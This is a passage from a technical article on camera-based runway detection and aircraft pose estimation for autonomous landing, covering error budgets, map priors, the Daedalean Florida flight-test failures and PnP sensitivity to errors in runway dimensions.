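The first formula does not contain distance, so a 1° heading error shifts the predicted position of any object near the middle of the image by the same number of pixels, whether the object is 500 m or 50 km away.

| Error | Shift of the threshold at 3,704 m | Shift of the threshold at 556 m |
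|---|---|---|
| 1° in pitch or heading | 15 pixels | 15 pixels |
| 1° in roll, runway near the image centre | 0.9 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
| 10 m sideways in aircraft position | 2.4 pixels | 16 pixels |
| 10 m along the approach in aircraft position | 0.1 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
| 5 m sideways in the map | 1.2 pixels | 8 pixels |

The 10 m figure matches the uncertainty that Daedalean assumed for its GPS recordings in Florida. The 5 m map error is realistic for free data. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners and found that it was usually wrong by a few metres, and by more where an airport had repainted the markings or the satellite imagery was misaligned. They considered an error of a few metres enough to make a training label unusable, and corrected every runway. The same error hardly affects a prediction made from 2 nautical miles away.

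With these figures, attitude error matters most far from the runway, and position and map errors become important close in. Attitude and aircraft position errors shift the predicted runway equally at a distance of 10 m / tan 1°, or 573 m. If the errors are independent, the builder can combine the pitch or heading error with the sideways position and map errors as a root sum of squares. This gives a total of about 16 pixels at 3,704 m and 24 pixels at 556 m, or one and a half runway widths at the longer range and a third of a width at the shorter one. The builder can use totals like these to set the size of the gate around the prediction.

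Whether attitude or position error is larger depends on the equipment. If the attitude is accurate to 0.1°, its contribution falls to 1.5 pixels, and a 10 m position error contributes more anywhere within 5.7 km. Attitude may therefore no longer be the main problem at 2 nautical miles for an aircraft with a good inertial unit. A better position source helps little if the inertial unit is poor.

A roll error rotates the image around its centre, so it moves the runway more when the runway is far from the centre. The effect in the table is small because the runway there is close to the centre, but in a crosswind it may be further out. LARD 2.0 allows the nose to point up to 24° away from the runway direction beyond 2.5 km, and at 24° the runway is nearly 400 pixels to one side. A roll error of 1° then moves it about 7 pixels.

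Attitude and position errors also shift the predicted runway differently. A heading error moves both ends sideways by about the same amount. At 556 m from the threshold, a sideways position error of 10 m moves the near end 16 pixels and the far end only 2.5. If a detected runway differs from its prediction, the pattern can therefore suggest which input is wrong. At 3,704 m, however, the same position error moves the near end 2.4 pixels and the far end 1.3, and detection noise may hide the difference.

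### Height traps

Mixing two height references is probably the easiest way to get a large error. Suppose the software leaves out a geoid undulation of 45 m when it compares a GNSS height with the threshold's published elevation. Its figure for the aircraft's height above the runway will be 45 m too high. It will then place the threshold too low in the image by 11 pixels at 3,704 m and by 72 pixels at 556 m, which is a full runway width in both cases. In most of the contiguous United States the undulation is negative, so the same mistake places the threshold too high.

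Only the difference between the aircraft and runway heights matters, so using sea-level heights for both would nearly cancel the error, because the undulation changes little over a few kilometres. The mistake can therefore go unnoticed in a simulator that uses one height reference throughout, and appear when somebody connects a real receiver. Where a database lacks the undulation, the software can interpolate it from a worldwide file of geoid heights that the US mapping agency NGA supplies from its EGM2008 gravity model, with a value every 2.5 arc-minutes (about 4.6 km of latitude).

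Daedalean's team later corrected the altitude in its GPS recordings using the altitude measured at touchdown. This works well for evaluating a test flight, but the correction isn't available during an approach because the aircraft hasn't touched down yet.

Barometric altitude is measured from a reference level that depends on the pressure setting. Near sea level, an error of one hectopascal in that setting changes the altitude by about 8 m, which shifts the runway's predicted position in the image by 2 pixels at a distance of 3,704 m and 13 pixels at 556 m. Shoouri and colleagues still took height from the simulated aircraft's barometer, because they found altitude from the camera less reliable.

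Another possible mistake is to use the airport's elevation for the threshold. Airport elevation is the height of the highest point of the landing area, and the threshold can be much lower. On a 3,000 m runway that climbs steadily at 1%, the two ends differ by 30 m. Using the airport elevation for the lower threshold would move the prediction 7 pixels at a distance of 3,704 m and 48 pixels at 556 m.

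Slope also changes the runway's shape in the image. If the example runway climbs at 1% away from the aircraft, its image at 3,704 m is 26 pixels tall instead of 22. The calculation accounts for this if each corner has its own height. A hump in the middle matters less. A 3 m hump bends the sidelines by half a pixel at 3,704 m and just over one pixel at 556 m.

Bougacha and colleagues found further reason not to take runway heights from a terrain model. When they rendered the same scenes with several virtual globes and flight simulators, the tools' elevation models gave different ground heights. They had to discard images of some runways because the surface rose and fell strongly every few tens of metres.

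### Camera calibration and timing

The formulas assume that the focal length, the optical centre and the lens distortion are known. To measure them, engineers photograph a checkerboard from many angles and find the camera parameters that best reproduce the positions of its corners. Zhu and colleagues did this for the virtual cameras in their simulator, which have a focal length of about 960 pixels, and got a mean error of 0.54 pixels. A real camera is unlikely to do better in service, because heat and vibration can move the lens after calibration. Shoouri and colleagues instead marked points with known world coordinates in landing images and fitted their camera's parameters to those points.

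A calibration error of half a pixel is small compared with the rest of the error budget. The mounting angles need more attention, because the aircraft's attitude sensors cannot detect when the camera moves on its bracket. Airborne laser scanners have the same problem, and *Scene-agnostic ALS boresight self-calibration (2026)* compared ways of solving it in flight. With only two flight lines, one method's yaw estimate differed from the reference by 0.076°, which would be 1.2 pixels in the example camera. The paper attributes this difference to the limited flight geometry. Calibrating the camera from straight approaches alone could cause similar errors, because a camera turned slightly to the right and a heading error to the left look alike in the image.

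Timing errors matter when the aircraft is rotating. If the attitude is 0.1 seconds older than the picture and the nose is swinging at 5° per second, the heading used in the prediction is wrong by 0.5°, which shifts the predicted runway by about 8 pixels. Forward motion matters much less. At 70 m/s the aircraft covers 7 m in that time, almost all of it along the approach, so the threshold moves by less than a pixel at either range.

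The delay was longer in Daedalean's test flights, where the onboard computer could run the runway detector at most once every 1.4 seconds. Between detections, the software estimated the runway's new position from the rotation of the image, but it lost the runway for a few seconds during hard manoeuvres. In the example camera, even a gentle turn of 3° per second would move the runway 65 pixels between two detections.

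Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by generating the images and the inertial data from the same trajectory on one clock. On an aircraft, the camera and the inertial unit also need a shared clock, and each image's time stamp should mark the middle of the exposure rather than when the image reached the computer. Without both, the aircraft will not match results from a simulator with perfect timing.

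### Whether anything blocks the view

So far the calculation assumes that nothing stands between the camera and the runway. Trees can hide the runway's corners, as in a photograph that Daedalean published, and a terrain model that includes treetops can predict such cases. For each corner, the software follows a straight line from the corner to the camera and compares its height with the surface below:

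line height = corner height + (camera height − corner height) × s / D

Here s is the horizontal distance from the corner, and D is now the horizontal distance from that corner to the camera. The surface hides the corner if it is higher than the line at any point. From 2 nautical miles, the Earth's curvature raises the ground by less than 0.3 m along the line to the threshold, so the software can ignore it at that distance. The grid spacing matters more, because a single row of trees can fall between points 30 m apart. Using the highest of the neighbouring points instead of their average makes the software less likely to miss an obstacle that the model does contain.

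Suppose 20 m trees stand 250 m before the example threshold. Obstacle rules should keep such trees away from large runways, but some small airfields have them. From 3,704 m, the line of sight to the near corners passes only 14 m above the ground at the trees, so the trees hide the corners and the first 115 m of the runway. This hidden part is only 1.5 pixels tall in the image. A network could easily mistake the tree line for the threshold and report a complete runway that starts 115 m too far away.

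As the aircraft descends, the line to the threshold gets steeper because the path is aimed to cross the threshold 15 m up. The near corners should come into view about 540 m out, but this distance is very sensitive to the height of the trees. If the trees are 17 m tall, the corners appear at about 960 m, and if they are 23 m tall, the corners stay hidden until about 380 m. ICAO's requirements allow an error of 3 m for terrain around an airport, and trees also grow. The software should therefore treat a line that passes within a few metres of the surface as uncertain, rather than clear or blocked.

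On a straight approach, a ridge further from the runway would have to almost reach the flight path to block the view of the threshold. From 3,704 m on the example path, the line of sight to the threshold is 113 m high at a point 2 km before the runway, just 7 m below the path the aircraft is about to fly. Such a ridge should therefore hide the threshold only from an aircraft that is dangerously low. If the threshold disappears behind rising ground when the model predicts a clear view, the aircraft may be lower than its navigation data indicate. During a turn towards the runway, or on an approach from an angle, a hill can block the view without being under the flight path.

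These predictions change how the system should interpret a detection, or the lack of one:

| Prediction | The network finds a runway there | The network finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the image, with a clear view | Expected | Suspect haze, a network failure, a wrong pose or wrong runway data |
| In the image, but the view is uncertain | Plausible, but check the near corners | Little can be concluded |
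| In the image, but wholly hidden | Suspect a false detection, a wrong pose or an outdated terrain model | Expected |

If only the near corners are hidden, the network should still find the rest of the runway, and the software can ignore the hidden corners when it calculates the pose. Detection in such views needs a separate test. Ducoffe and colleagues limited their main detection task to fully visible runways, so a good score on it is little evidence that a network can detect a runway partly hidden by trees.

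## Using the prediction to narrow the search and pick the right runway

The predicted outline shows which part of the image to search and which of several detected runways is the intended one, but many published designs don't use it for either purpose. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) lists several recent systems that find the runway with YOLO, a family of fast object-detection networks. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a common next step, in which the software keeps the detection with the highest confidence score and pairs its keypoints with the runway's known coordinates.

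A confidence score measures how much something looks like a runway, not which runway it is. If a parallel runway 200 m to the right gets the higher score, the system calculates a position about 200 m too far left and guides the aircraft towards the wrong runway.

Software can apply a map prior in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest. It can rank the detections by their distance from the predicted position, reject those outside a set region around it, crop the image before detection, or give the network the predicted outline as an input. A stronger prior removes more wrong answers but makes an error in the prediction harder to notice.

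### Ranking the detections

To rank detections, the software needs an estimate of how far the runway could plausibly be from its predicted position. Suppose errors in the aircraft's pitch and heading have a standard deviation of 0.5°, and errors in its sideways and vertical position have a standard deviation of 10 m. At 3,704 m (2 nautical miles) from the threshold, the angular errors move the predicted threshold by 7.7 pixels in the example camera, and the position errors move it by 2.4 pixels. If these errors are independent, their combined standard deviation σ is about 8 pixels.

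The software could simply choose the nearest detection, or it could combine distance with the network's confidence c:

score = ln c − d² / 2σ²

Here d is the distance in pixels between the detection and the prediction. This assumes that c behaves like a probability, which a network's raw score often does not. Even this mild prior has a lot of influence. A detection with confidence 0.5 exactly at the predicted position beats one with confidence 0.95 more than 9 pixels away.

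Ranking works well for parallel runways when the network detects both, because an error in the aircraft's attitude or position shifts both by nearly the same amount. The two runways are 48 pixels apart at 3,704 m, so the wrong one is nearer to the prediction only if the error shifts the prediction more than 24 pixels toward it, which has a probability of about 0.2%.

Ranking fails when the network misses the intended runway. The software then chooses the parallel runway because it is the nearest detection, however far away it is.

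Daedalean's Visual Landing System may work this way, but Balduzzi and colleagues don't cover runway selection in their design chapter. It is therefore unclear whether the system's database matching only takes the nearest detection or also limits how far away that detection can be.

### Setting a gate

A gate is such a limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution with the same σ in both image directions, the probability that the runway lies more than r pixels from its predicted position is:

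P = exp(−r² / 2σ²)

Setting P to 0.001 gives r = 3.72σ, which is about 30 pixels at 3,704 m. The same calculation at other distances gives:

| | 6,000 m | 3,704 m | 556 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 7.9 pixels | 8.1 pixels | 18 pixels |
| Radius of a 99.9% gate | 29 pixels | 30 pixels | 66 pixels |
| Offset of a parallel runway 200 m away | 30 pixels | 48 pixels | 319 pixels |
| Chance that the gate accepts the parallel runway | About 43% | About 1% | Negligible |

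These figures leave out map errors and the network's own error in placing the runway, which a builder should add to σ.

At 6 km the parallel runway is on the edge of the gate, so the gate is little help there. The system could wait until the aircraft is closer, or the builder could fit better attitude sensors. With an attitude standard deviation of 0.1°, the gate at 6 km shrinks to 8 pixels and clearly excludes the parallel runway.

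Attitude errors can last for many seconds, so consecutive frames tend to share the same error. It is therefore more accurate to expect a 99.9% gate to exclude the right runway for much of one approach in a thousand than for a single frame in every thousand.

The gate is also much looser along the approach than across it. At 3,704 m, 30 pixels sideways is about 126 m. The threshold is only 50 pixels below the horizon, so on flat ground 30 pixels up or down stretches the gate from 1.4 km before the threshold to 5.5 km beyond it. A straight road on the extended centre line could easily fall inside, and so could a taxiway 100 m to one side, which is 24 pixels away.

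Comparing size and shape as well as position removes some of these objects. *Methods and apparatus for runway segmentation using sensor analysis*, a 2010 Honeywell patent by Feyereisen, Hamza and colleagues, describes an early version of this comparison. The software extracts a connected patch from the camera image and compares it with a runway template from a synthetic vision system to decide whether the patch contains a runway.

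Another approach is to exclude ambiguous airports. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) limits its runway detector to situations where the aircraft is inside the approach cone of only one runway. The cone is the range of positions and angles expected during a landing.

The effect of this rule depends on the width of the cone. Daedalean's operating limits allow the aircraft to be up to 5° off the centre line, measured from a point 2 km beyond the threshold. If two runways are 200 m apart with their thresholds side by side, an aircraft lined up with one is 2.0° off the other at 2 nautical miles from the threshold and 4.5° off at 0.3, so it is within the limits for both throughout the approach. Checking those limits cannot distinguish the runways, and a one-runway rule with a cone that wide would exclude the airport.

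### What happened at Vero Beach

Daedalean's Florida flights included Vero Beach Regional, which has two parallel runways. The team had used no pictures of either in training. Runway 12L is 1,068 m long and 23 m wide, while 12R is 2,229 m long and 32 m wide.

The aircraft made four approaches to runway 12L on the first flight, and the system performed well on two. On the other two, the network detected several runways, including the parallel one, which came into view first, and the system never established a track on 12L. According to the main text of the report by Balduzzi and colleagues, the system gave no guidance because its uncertainty estimates were too high.

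On the second flight, the system performed well on all three approaches to 12R, despite severe sun glare and some hard turns. The only error the engineers report on those approaches came from an incorrect runway width in the database. The larger runway may simply be easier to detect from far away, but seven approaches at one airport are too few to tell.

More worryingly, the report's appendix lists two approaches, the sixth and eighth of flight 2, on which the system tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The main text also numbers the failures six and eight, but places them on flight 1.

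The appendix may have swapped the flights. It describes flight 2 as having nine approaches, with brief losses of tracking on the second and fourth, which is how the main text describes flight 1. If so, the two accounts cover the same failures but differ on whether the system gave no guidance or wrong guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a later version easily recognises the situation and withholds guidance. Even so, the recordings need to be checked before these flights are cited as evidence that the system fails safely.

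A gate could have removed the parallel runway from the candidates if the runways are far enough apart to distinguish, given how accurately the aircraft's attitude is known. It would not have helped the network detect 12L.

### The river with two bridges

While the aircraft was cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river. Two bridges across it looked like the threshold and far end of a runway.

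This is hard to reconcile with the hazard analysis in the same report, where Balduzzi and colleagues argue that database matching confines false positives (tracks that are not runways) to objects close to a real runway. They do not say how far the river was from the nearest runway, so this case does not strictly disprove the claim. But a track that appears in cruise between airports suggests that the matching did not restrict what the system tracked in Florida.

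The claim is more plausible for guidance than for detection. The system gives no guidance without a database match, and no database entry corresponds to a river. This protection depends on a correct aircraft position and a tight definition of "close". The engineers' fault tree still includes locking onto an object that is not a runway as a possible cause of erroneous guidance.

Tracking over several frames does not solve the problem either. The Daedalean tracker has its own gate, but centres it on where earlier detections suggest the object will be next, so it can follow a river as steadily as a runway. For random false detections, Balduzzi and colleagues show that a false track is unlikely:

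probability of a false track ≤ (A p)ⁿ

Here p is the probability of a false detection in one frame, A is the fraction of the image in which the detections must fall, and n is the number of consecutive detections needed. A gate with a 30-pixel radius covers only 0.27% of the example image, so it would make random false tracks extremely rare.

However, the formula assumes that false detections are independent, and a river looks much the same in every frame. The engineers attributed the false positives in Florida to real objects like this. They blamed a lack of training data and a deliberate choice to accept more false detections to miss fewer runways. A map-based gate would have rejected the river if no runway was expected in that part of the image.

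### Cropping the image before detection

Cropping the image applies the prior before detection, so the detector never processes the area outside the crop. At 3,704 m, the example runway with a 30-pixel margin on every side fits in a crop of about 71 by 82 pixels, less than 1% of the image.

The main benefit of cropping is that it preserves detail. Suppose the camera records 4,096 pixels across the same field of view, and the software shrinks the image to 1,024 for the detector. The near end of the runway is then 11 pixels wide, compared with 43 in a crop from the original. A crop also removes roads, rivers and other runways that the network could mistake for the right one.

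Engineers used this method before neural networks became common in runway detection, particularly with infrared cameras, whose images have low resolution and little texture. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Infrared-Inertial Navigation for Commercial Aircraft Precision Landing in Low Visibility*, describe a system for landing in fog without GPS. It works as follows:

1. The software projects the surveyed runway into the image using the aircraft's estimated pose.
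2. It calculates how errors in each of the six pose values would move the projected points, and sizes the search region accordingly.
3. It finds short straight lines in this region, and keeps those that lie close to a predicted runway edge and within 3° of its direction.
4. It joins the remaining lines into the four edges of the runway.

After the first few frames, the software uses the previous detection to set the region instead. The team tested the method on data recorded from 500 feet down to 47 feet during a foggy approach. The region contained less than 25% of the image's pixels.

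Zhang and colleagues found that if the band around a predicted edge is too narrow, it misses the edge, and if it is too wide, it lets in other lines. They chose two standard deviations. If the row and column errors are independent and normal, the end of a real edge falls outside such a band about 9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the gate calculated above. Using the previous detection is also risky because one early mistake can put the next search in the wrong place.

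*Optical Navigation Sensor for Runway Relative Positioning of Aircraft during Final Approach* (Hiba, Gáti and Manecy, 2021) reviews several other systems that have used similar regions. One projects runway corners from a state's Aeronautical Information Publication and then refines the outline using lines in the image. Its infrared camera could detect the runway surface from 2 km, but the colour images showed the markings only within 600 m.

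*Real-Time Runway Detection for Infrared Aerial Image Using Synthetic Vision* goes further by placing a virtual runway over the infrared image. It uses the brightness of the pixels there to draw a starting contour, then adjusts the contour until it fits the real runway. The virtual runway's shape also helps determine when the adjustment stops, so it influences the reported shape.

If the prediction is wrong, the runway may be outside the crop, and no later processing can recover it. The result may look just like a runway hidden by fog. The crop may also cut off part of the runway, which is worse if the network reports the edge of the crop as the end of the runway.

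### Matching stored pictures of a runway

Some earlier systems stored the runway's appearance instead of its coordinates. *Method of Image Based Navigation for Precision Guidance and Landing* (Mohan, 2011), a Honeywell patent application, proposed photographing each runway from a helicopter at known positions to build a set of up to 100 images. During an approach, software would find the stored image closest to the camera's view and use the differences between the two to correct the aircraft's navigation system.

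*Machine Vision Identification of Airport Runways With Visible and Infrared Videos* (Moore, Schubert and colleagues, 2016), a study from NASA and Old Dominion University, tested how well such matching can identify a runway. The researchers used 19 recorded approaches to nine runways, by day and night and in clear weather, rain and fog. They chose reference images about every nautical mile along each approach and matched distinctive local patterns in these images against every video frame. A probability model then estimated which approach the aircraft was on.

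The system usually identified the right runway and rejected the other eight, often with a probability above 90%. However, the reference images for each approach came from the same video that the team was testing, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. A more realistic test used images from one flight to recognise the runway on another. With an ordinary camera, this worked well only when both flights were in good visibility and at the same time of day. At one airport, two clear daytime flights matched each other strongly, but neither matched a flight in fog.

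The team had few repeated flights and called its conclusions on this point tentative. Schubert and colleagues cite an FAA figure of more than 500 wrong-runway incidents since 1999 as motivation for the research in their slides on the same work, *Machine Vision for Airport Runway Identification*. They expected a practical database to need reasonably current images from different times of day and seasons, taken with the same type of sensor. Computing time would grow in proportion to the database's size.

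The simulated system by Shoouri and colleagues still uses the idea in a more limited form. A neural network first finds the runway, and the software then matches details inside the detected box to a reference image. For most builders, though, coordinates are a better choice than images, because snow or darkness does not change where the runway's corners are.

### Giving the network the predicted outline

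The strongest way to use the map as a prior is to give the prediction to the network as input. The software could draw the expected outline as an extra image layer alongside red, green and blue, blurred to show how uncertain the prediction is. The network could then learn to rely on the outline when the runway is faint and on the picture when the runway is clear.

Published examples are rare. The US patent *Vision based autonomous landing using flight path vector* (2020) describes a neural network that uses camera video, runway data and the aircraft's state to identify parts of the runway and possible obstacles. The abstract gives no test results, so it is not evidence that the idea works.

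When a network receives the predicted runway outline as input, the typical failure is that it learns to copy the outline. This is especially likely if engineers make the training labels by projecting runway coordinates into the image, as Acubed did. If they use the same projection for the input, the input contains the correct answer, and the network can score perfectly without using the image.

To prevent this, the builder should shift and distort the outlines during training by at least as much as the expected errors in flight. Some training examples should also have an outline where there is no runway, or an outline of the wrong runway. The builder can then test the trained network by moving the outline over the same image. If the image is clear, the reported runway should hardly move. If the outline moves 20 pixels and the reported runway moves 15, the network is mostly copying the outline.

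### When the system finds what it expects

The main objection to a strong prior is that the system may report a runway because it is on the map rather than because the camera shows it. Suppose the software starts with a 99.9% probability that the runway is inside the gate, and the image evidence then favours "no runway" by 100:1. The odds in favour of a runway fall from 999:1 to about 10:1, so the software still reports one with 91% confidence. If somebody has spoofed the GNSS signal or the database has the wrong coordinates, the initial 99.9% was not justified.

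The danger is greatest in poor visibility, when the real edges are faint. Software that keeps only lines near the predicted edges may then combine lines from a taxiway, a fence and a ditch into a false runway. The result will match the map well because the software has already discarded the lines far from the prediction.

One reply is to keep a second detector running on the whole image with no map input. The software compares the two results before applying any gate to the second:

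| Detector with the prior | Detector without it | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Runway near the prediction | The same runway | Continue |
| Runway near the prediction | Only a different runway | Suspect the prediction and withhold guidance |
| Nothing | A runway elsewhere | Suspect the aircraft's pose or the runway data |
| Runway near the prediction | Nothing | Expected at long range, but suspicious close in |

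For the last row, the builder needs to measure the distance at which the second detector becomes reliable. Hiba and colleagues considered detection beyond 1 km difficult without a good initial guess, and their own full-image method worked between 600 m and 50 m from the threshold of a 30 m wide runway. Neural networks can work from farther away. The Daedalean detector searched the whole image, and on the first Florida approach the system engaged at about 1.9 nautical miles (3.5 km), although its training data had included that runway.

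The second detector is most useful if it works differently from the first. If both use the same network, or two networks trained on the same pictures, they may both mistake the same taxiway for a runway. Their agreement then shows only that the prior did not cause the mistake. The method by Hiba and colleagues finds the white bars painted at the threshold without a neural network, checking their order and spacing to pick out the right ones from up to a hundred bright shapes. It would probably fail in different circumstances from a neural network, such as where the paint has worn away.

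Running a second detector also takes computing power, which was already short on the Daedalean test aircraft, but the detector does not have to process every frame. A wrong database entry stays wrong for the whole approach, so searching the full image every second or two should be enough to catch it, as long as the system waits for the first search to finish before starting guidance.

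## Computing the aircraft's position from published runway dimensions

Once the system has found the right runway, it has to compute the aircraft's position from the runway's outline in the image. A camera records directions, not distances, so the outline alone isn't enough. If every length in a scene shrinks by a third, including the aircraft's distance and height, the image stays the same. The 45 m by 3,000 m example runway seen from 3,704 m away and 209 m up has the same outline as a 30 m by 2,000 m runway seen from 2,469 m away and 139 m up.

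Engineers call this scale ambiguity. To resolve it, the system needs at least one real length, and the published width is the obvious choice:

distance = focal length × width / width in pixels

For the example runway, 887 × 45 / 10.8 gives a distance of about 3,700 m. The formula assumes that the camera looks along the runway. A 1% error in the published width causes a 1% error in the distance at any range, but a one-pixel error in the measured width of the near end matters much more at long range. It changes the distance by about 340 m at 3,704 m from the threshold, and by 8 m at 556 m.

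The runway's length is a poorer source of scale. From 3,704 m away, the runway is only 22 pixels tall in the image, and that pixel count depends on the aircraft's height as well as its distance.

### Six image parameters and a width

Daedalean's Visual Landing System uses only the runway's width to set the scale. Its fixed formula computes a pose from the six quantities that the second network outputs.

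The vanishing point represents a direction, so it doesn't move in the image when the aircraft changes position without turning. Its coordinates give the camera's heading and pitch relative to the runway. The three angles, which describe how the sidelines and threshold lie around that point, give the roll, height and sideways offset. The pixel distance from the vanishing point to the threshold then gives the aircraft's distance from the threshold. The height, offset and distance are all in runway widths, so multiplying them by the width in the database converts them to metres.

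For a level camera on the centre line, the conversion reduces to two formulas:

height = width / (2 tan(α / 2))

distance = focal length × height / t

Here α is the angle between the sidelines in the image, and t is the pixel distance from the vanishing point to the threshold. At a distance of 3,704 m, α is 12.3° and t is 50 pixels. These values yield the original height of 209 m and distance of about 3,700 m.

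An error of 1° in α changes the height by about 17 m and the distance by about 300 m at this range. At 556 m, the same error changes the height by only 1 m and the distance by only 12 m. Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they calculated the sensitivity of their own formula for a 30 m wide runway. Height was sensitive to one of the angles when the aircraft was far away and high. Within 1 km, with the aircraft lined up, errors in the six parameters had very little effect on distance, height or glide slope.

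They also simulated two approaches with random network errors. The raw positions were noisy, and a Kalman filter, which combines successive measurements with a model of the aircraft's motion, removed most of the noise. The simulation probably overstates the filter's benefit, because it drew an independent error for each frame. In the training approaches, the real network's errors took about three seconds, or 18 frames, to become independent. A filter also cannot remove the effect of a wrong runway width in the database, because the width is wrong by the same amount in every frame.

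### Fitting a pose to the corners

The alternative is Perspective-n-Point (PnP), which starts from points with known real-world coordinates, usually the four runway corners. The software guesses a pose, projects the corners into the image, and measures how far each one lands from where the network detected it. It then adjusts the pose to make this total as small as possible:

total = sum over the corners of (pixel distance)² / σ²

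The σ for each corner is its expected error in pixels. Using σ to weight the corners makes a blurred corner count for less without discarding it. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate σ along with each corner's location. They report that standard solvers work for approach angles of at least 1° above the ground, and that the calculation becomes sensitive to small pixel errors at low altitude.

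In PnP, the scale comes from the runway coordinates, which place the near corners 45 m apart and the far corners 3,000 m beyond them. The image positions of four corners give eight numbers for six unknowns, and the two extra numbers allow statistical tests of the fit. Daedalean's six parameters don't allow such tests, since every set of six corresponds to some pose. Three corners give just enough numbers, but up to four different poses can fit them.

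In their simulated landing system, Shoouri and colleagues used one PnP algorithm for position and another for orientation, because the one that was better at position could make larger orientation errors. As the aircraft went from 800 m to 20 m from the runway, they used its corners, then switched to the aiming-point markings, two broad white bars painted further along it. Anyone copying this method also needs surveyed coordinates for the markings.

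### Why corners alone are fragile

When trees hide the runway's near corners or the corners fall outside the image, the sidelines usually remain visible. In Daedalean's design, the calculated height doesn't depend on the threshold's position in the image. If the network mistakes a tree line for the threshold, the distance will be wrong but the height can still be right.

Even when all four corners are visible, a small error in one can cause a large error in the computed position. Suppose that, at 3,704 m, the network places one near corner of the example runway one pixel too far outward. The near end then looks 11.8 pixels wide instead of 10.8, so the runway seems closer. A PnP fit with all six unknowns free puts the aircraft about 290 m too close and 25 m too low.

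Fixing the attitude from inertial sensors helps, because the fit can no longer trade pitch against height and distance. If every corner coordinate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one pixel, the position errors at 3,704 m are:

| Standard deviation of the error | Attitude unknown | Attitude known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 465 m | 215 m |
| Height | 42 m | 11 m |

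These figures shrink in proportion to the pixel error, so a network accurate to a fifth of a pixel would reduce 465 m to 93 m. A camera with a longer focal length in pixels reduces them in the same way.

In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) found an even larger benefit from known attitude when they calculated protection levels. These are error bounds that hold with a stated probability even if a corner is badly wrong and the fault goes undetected. They simulated a 50 m by 3,000 m runway and a camera with about eight times the example's focal length in pixels. At 2 km, knowing the attitude reduced the bound on distance error from over 700 m to under 140 m. The bounds on sideways and height errors fell from tens of metres to about 2.5 m and 6 m, respectively.

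Real attitude is never known exactly. In the example, if the fit treats the pitch as exact when it is wrong by 0.1°, the fitted position moves by about 160 m in distance and 16 m in height. The builder should therefore give the fit the attitude as another measurement, with its own uncertainty. Using measured attitude also makes the result depend on inertial data, which Balduzzi and colleagues kept out of their filter so that the system's output would depend on images alone.

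Using more keypoints is another remedy. For an aircraft 1 km from the threshold with unknown attitude, Bruvik and colleagues reduced the distance bound from over 400 m with four corners to under 26 m with 30 points along the runway edges. But their calculation assumes that the points' real-world coordinates are correct. If a builder calculates all 30 from one published width, an error in that width moves every point on an edge together, and adding points doesn't reduce that error.

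A solver can also fit lines and points together. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* trains a network to find named runway lines for such solvers, but does not test their effect on pose accuracy. Corners remain common partly because they are easy to label. Ducoffe and colleagues knew of the instability when they chose corners for their LARD images. Corner labels let them include YouTube landing videos, which had no description of the camera or the aircraft's position.

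### The wrong width at Vero Beach

On the first approach to runway 12R at Vero Beach during the Florida test flights, the Daedalean system slightly underestimated both its distance from the runway and its height above it. Balduzzi and colleagues traced the offset to a runway width in the database that was "slightly off". The system's glide slope angle still stayed within 0.3° of the angle from GPS.

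The formulas above explain this combination. Height is proportional to the width, and distance is proportional to height, so a width that is 5% too small makes both 5% too small. At 1 nautical mile (1,852 m) on the example approach, the system would report:

| | True value | With a width 5% too small | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the threshold | 1,852 m | 1,759 m | 93 m |
| Height above the threshold | 112 m | 106 m | 6 m |
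| Angle up from the threshold | 3.5° | 3.5° | None |

The angle is more than 3° because the path crosses the threshold 15 m up. It depends on the ratio of height to distance, so an error in the width cancels out. Daedalean measured its deviations from points beyond the threshold, which the width error does not move. This makes the cancellation slightly imperfect, but the difference in this example is at most about 0.05°.

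An aircraft that follows the angle therefore stays close to the right path, and the errors in metres shrink as it descends. At a height of 15 m over the threshold, a 5% error is less than a metre. The error matters more to anything that depends on distance, such as a decision to abandon the landing at a set range. The closing speed calculated from successive positions is also 5% too low, so an aircraft flying at 70 m/s would seem to be flying at 66.5 m/s.

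Balduzzi and colleagues list runway 12R as 32 m wide but don't state the width in the database. An FAA approach chart, *RNAV (GPS) RWY 12R* (2026), gives 100 ft (30.5 m), about 5% less. If the database held 30.5 m and the network detected edges 32 m apart, the system would have underestimated distance and height, as it did. This explanation is a guess, and the chart is five years newer than the flight. A database width of 32 m and a true width of 30.5 m would instead have made the runway seem too far away.

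It is also unclear how many runways had the problem. The report's appendix describes the same kind of error on two approaches labeled 12L, the parallel runway, but these labels conflict with the main text. The report's fault tree includes wrong database values as a cause of erroneous guidance.

The same mistake affects a PnP fit differently, because the corner coordinates also contain the length. Suppose the width is 5% too small and the length is correct:

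| Method, at 3,704 m | Distance error | Height error |
|---|---|---|
| Six parameters and width | 185 m too close | 10 m too low |
| Four corners, attitude unknown | About 200 m too close | 17 m too low |
| Four corners, attitude known exactly | About 40 m too close | 2 m too low |

With the attitude unknown, the fit still takes the distance mainly from the runway's width, then lowers the height further to match the runway's length in the image. This makes the angle up from the threshold about 0.1° too low, so the width error now affects the angle too. With the attitude known, the length keeps the distance near its true value. A builder who moves from six parameters to PnP should therefore repeat the error analysis rather than assume that the width error leaves the angles unchanged.

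### Correcting for runway slope

Daedalean's formula gives the height above the plane of the runway, extended back towards the aircraft. If the runway slopes, this plane isn't level. The correction is:

height above threshold = height above runway plane − slope × distance

The slope is positive if the runway climbs away from the aircraft. For a 1% climb, the extended plane is 18.5 m below the threshold at 1 nautical mile. An aircraft 112 m above the threshold would therefore seem to be 130.5 m above it. The error in the angle is almost 0.6° at every distance, close to the 0.7° limit of the glideslope range that Acubed used. An autopilot that used the uncorrected figure would descend to fix the apparent error and fly too low.

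Slope cannot account for the offset on 12R. The airport directory page *Vero Beach Regional Airport (VRB)* lists the elevations of the two ends as 23.3 ft and 20.1 ft. That is a slope of 0.04%, which changes the height by less than a metre at 1 nautical mile.

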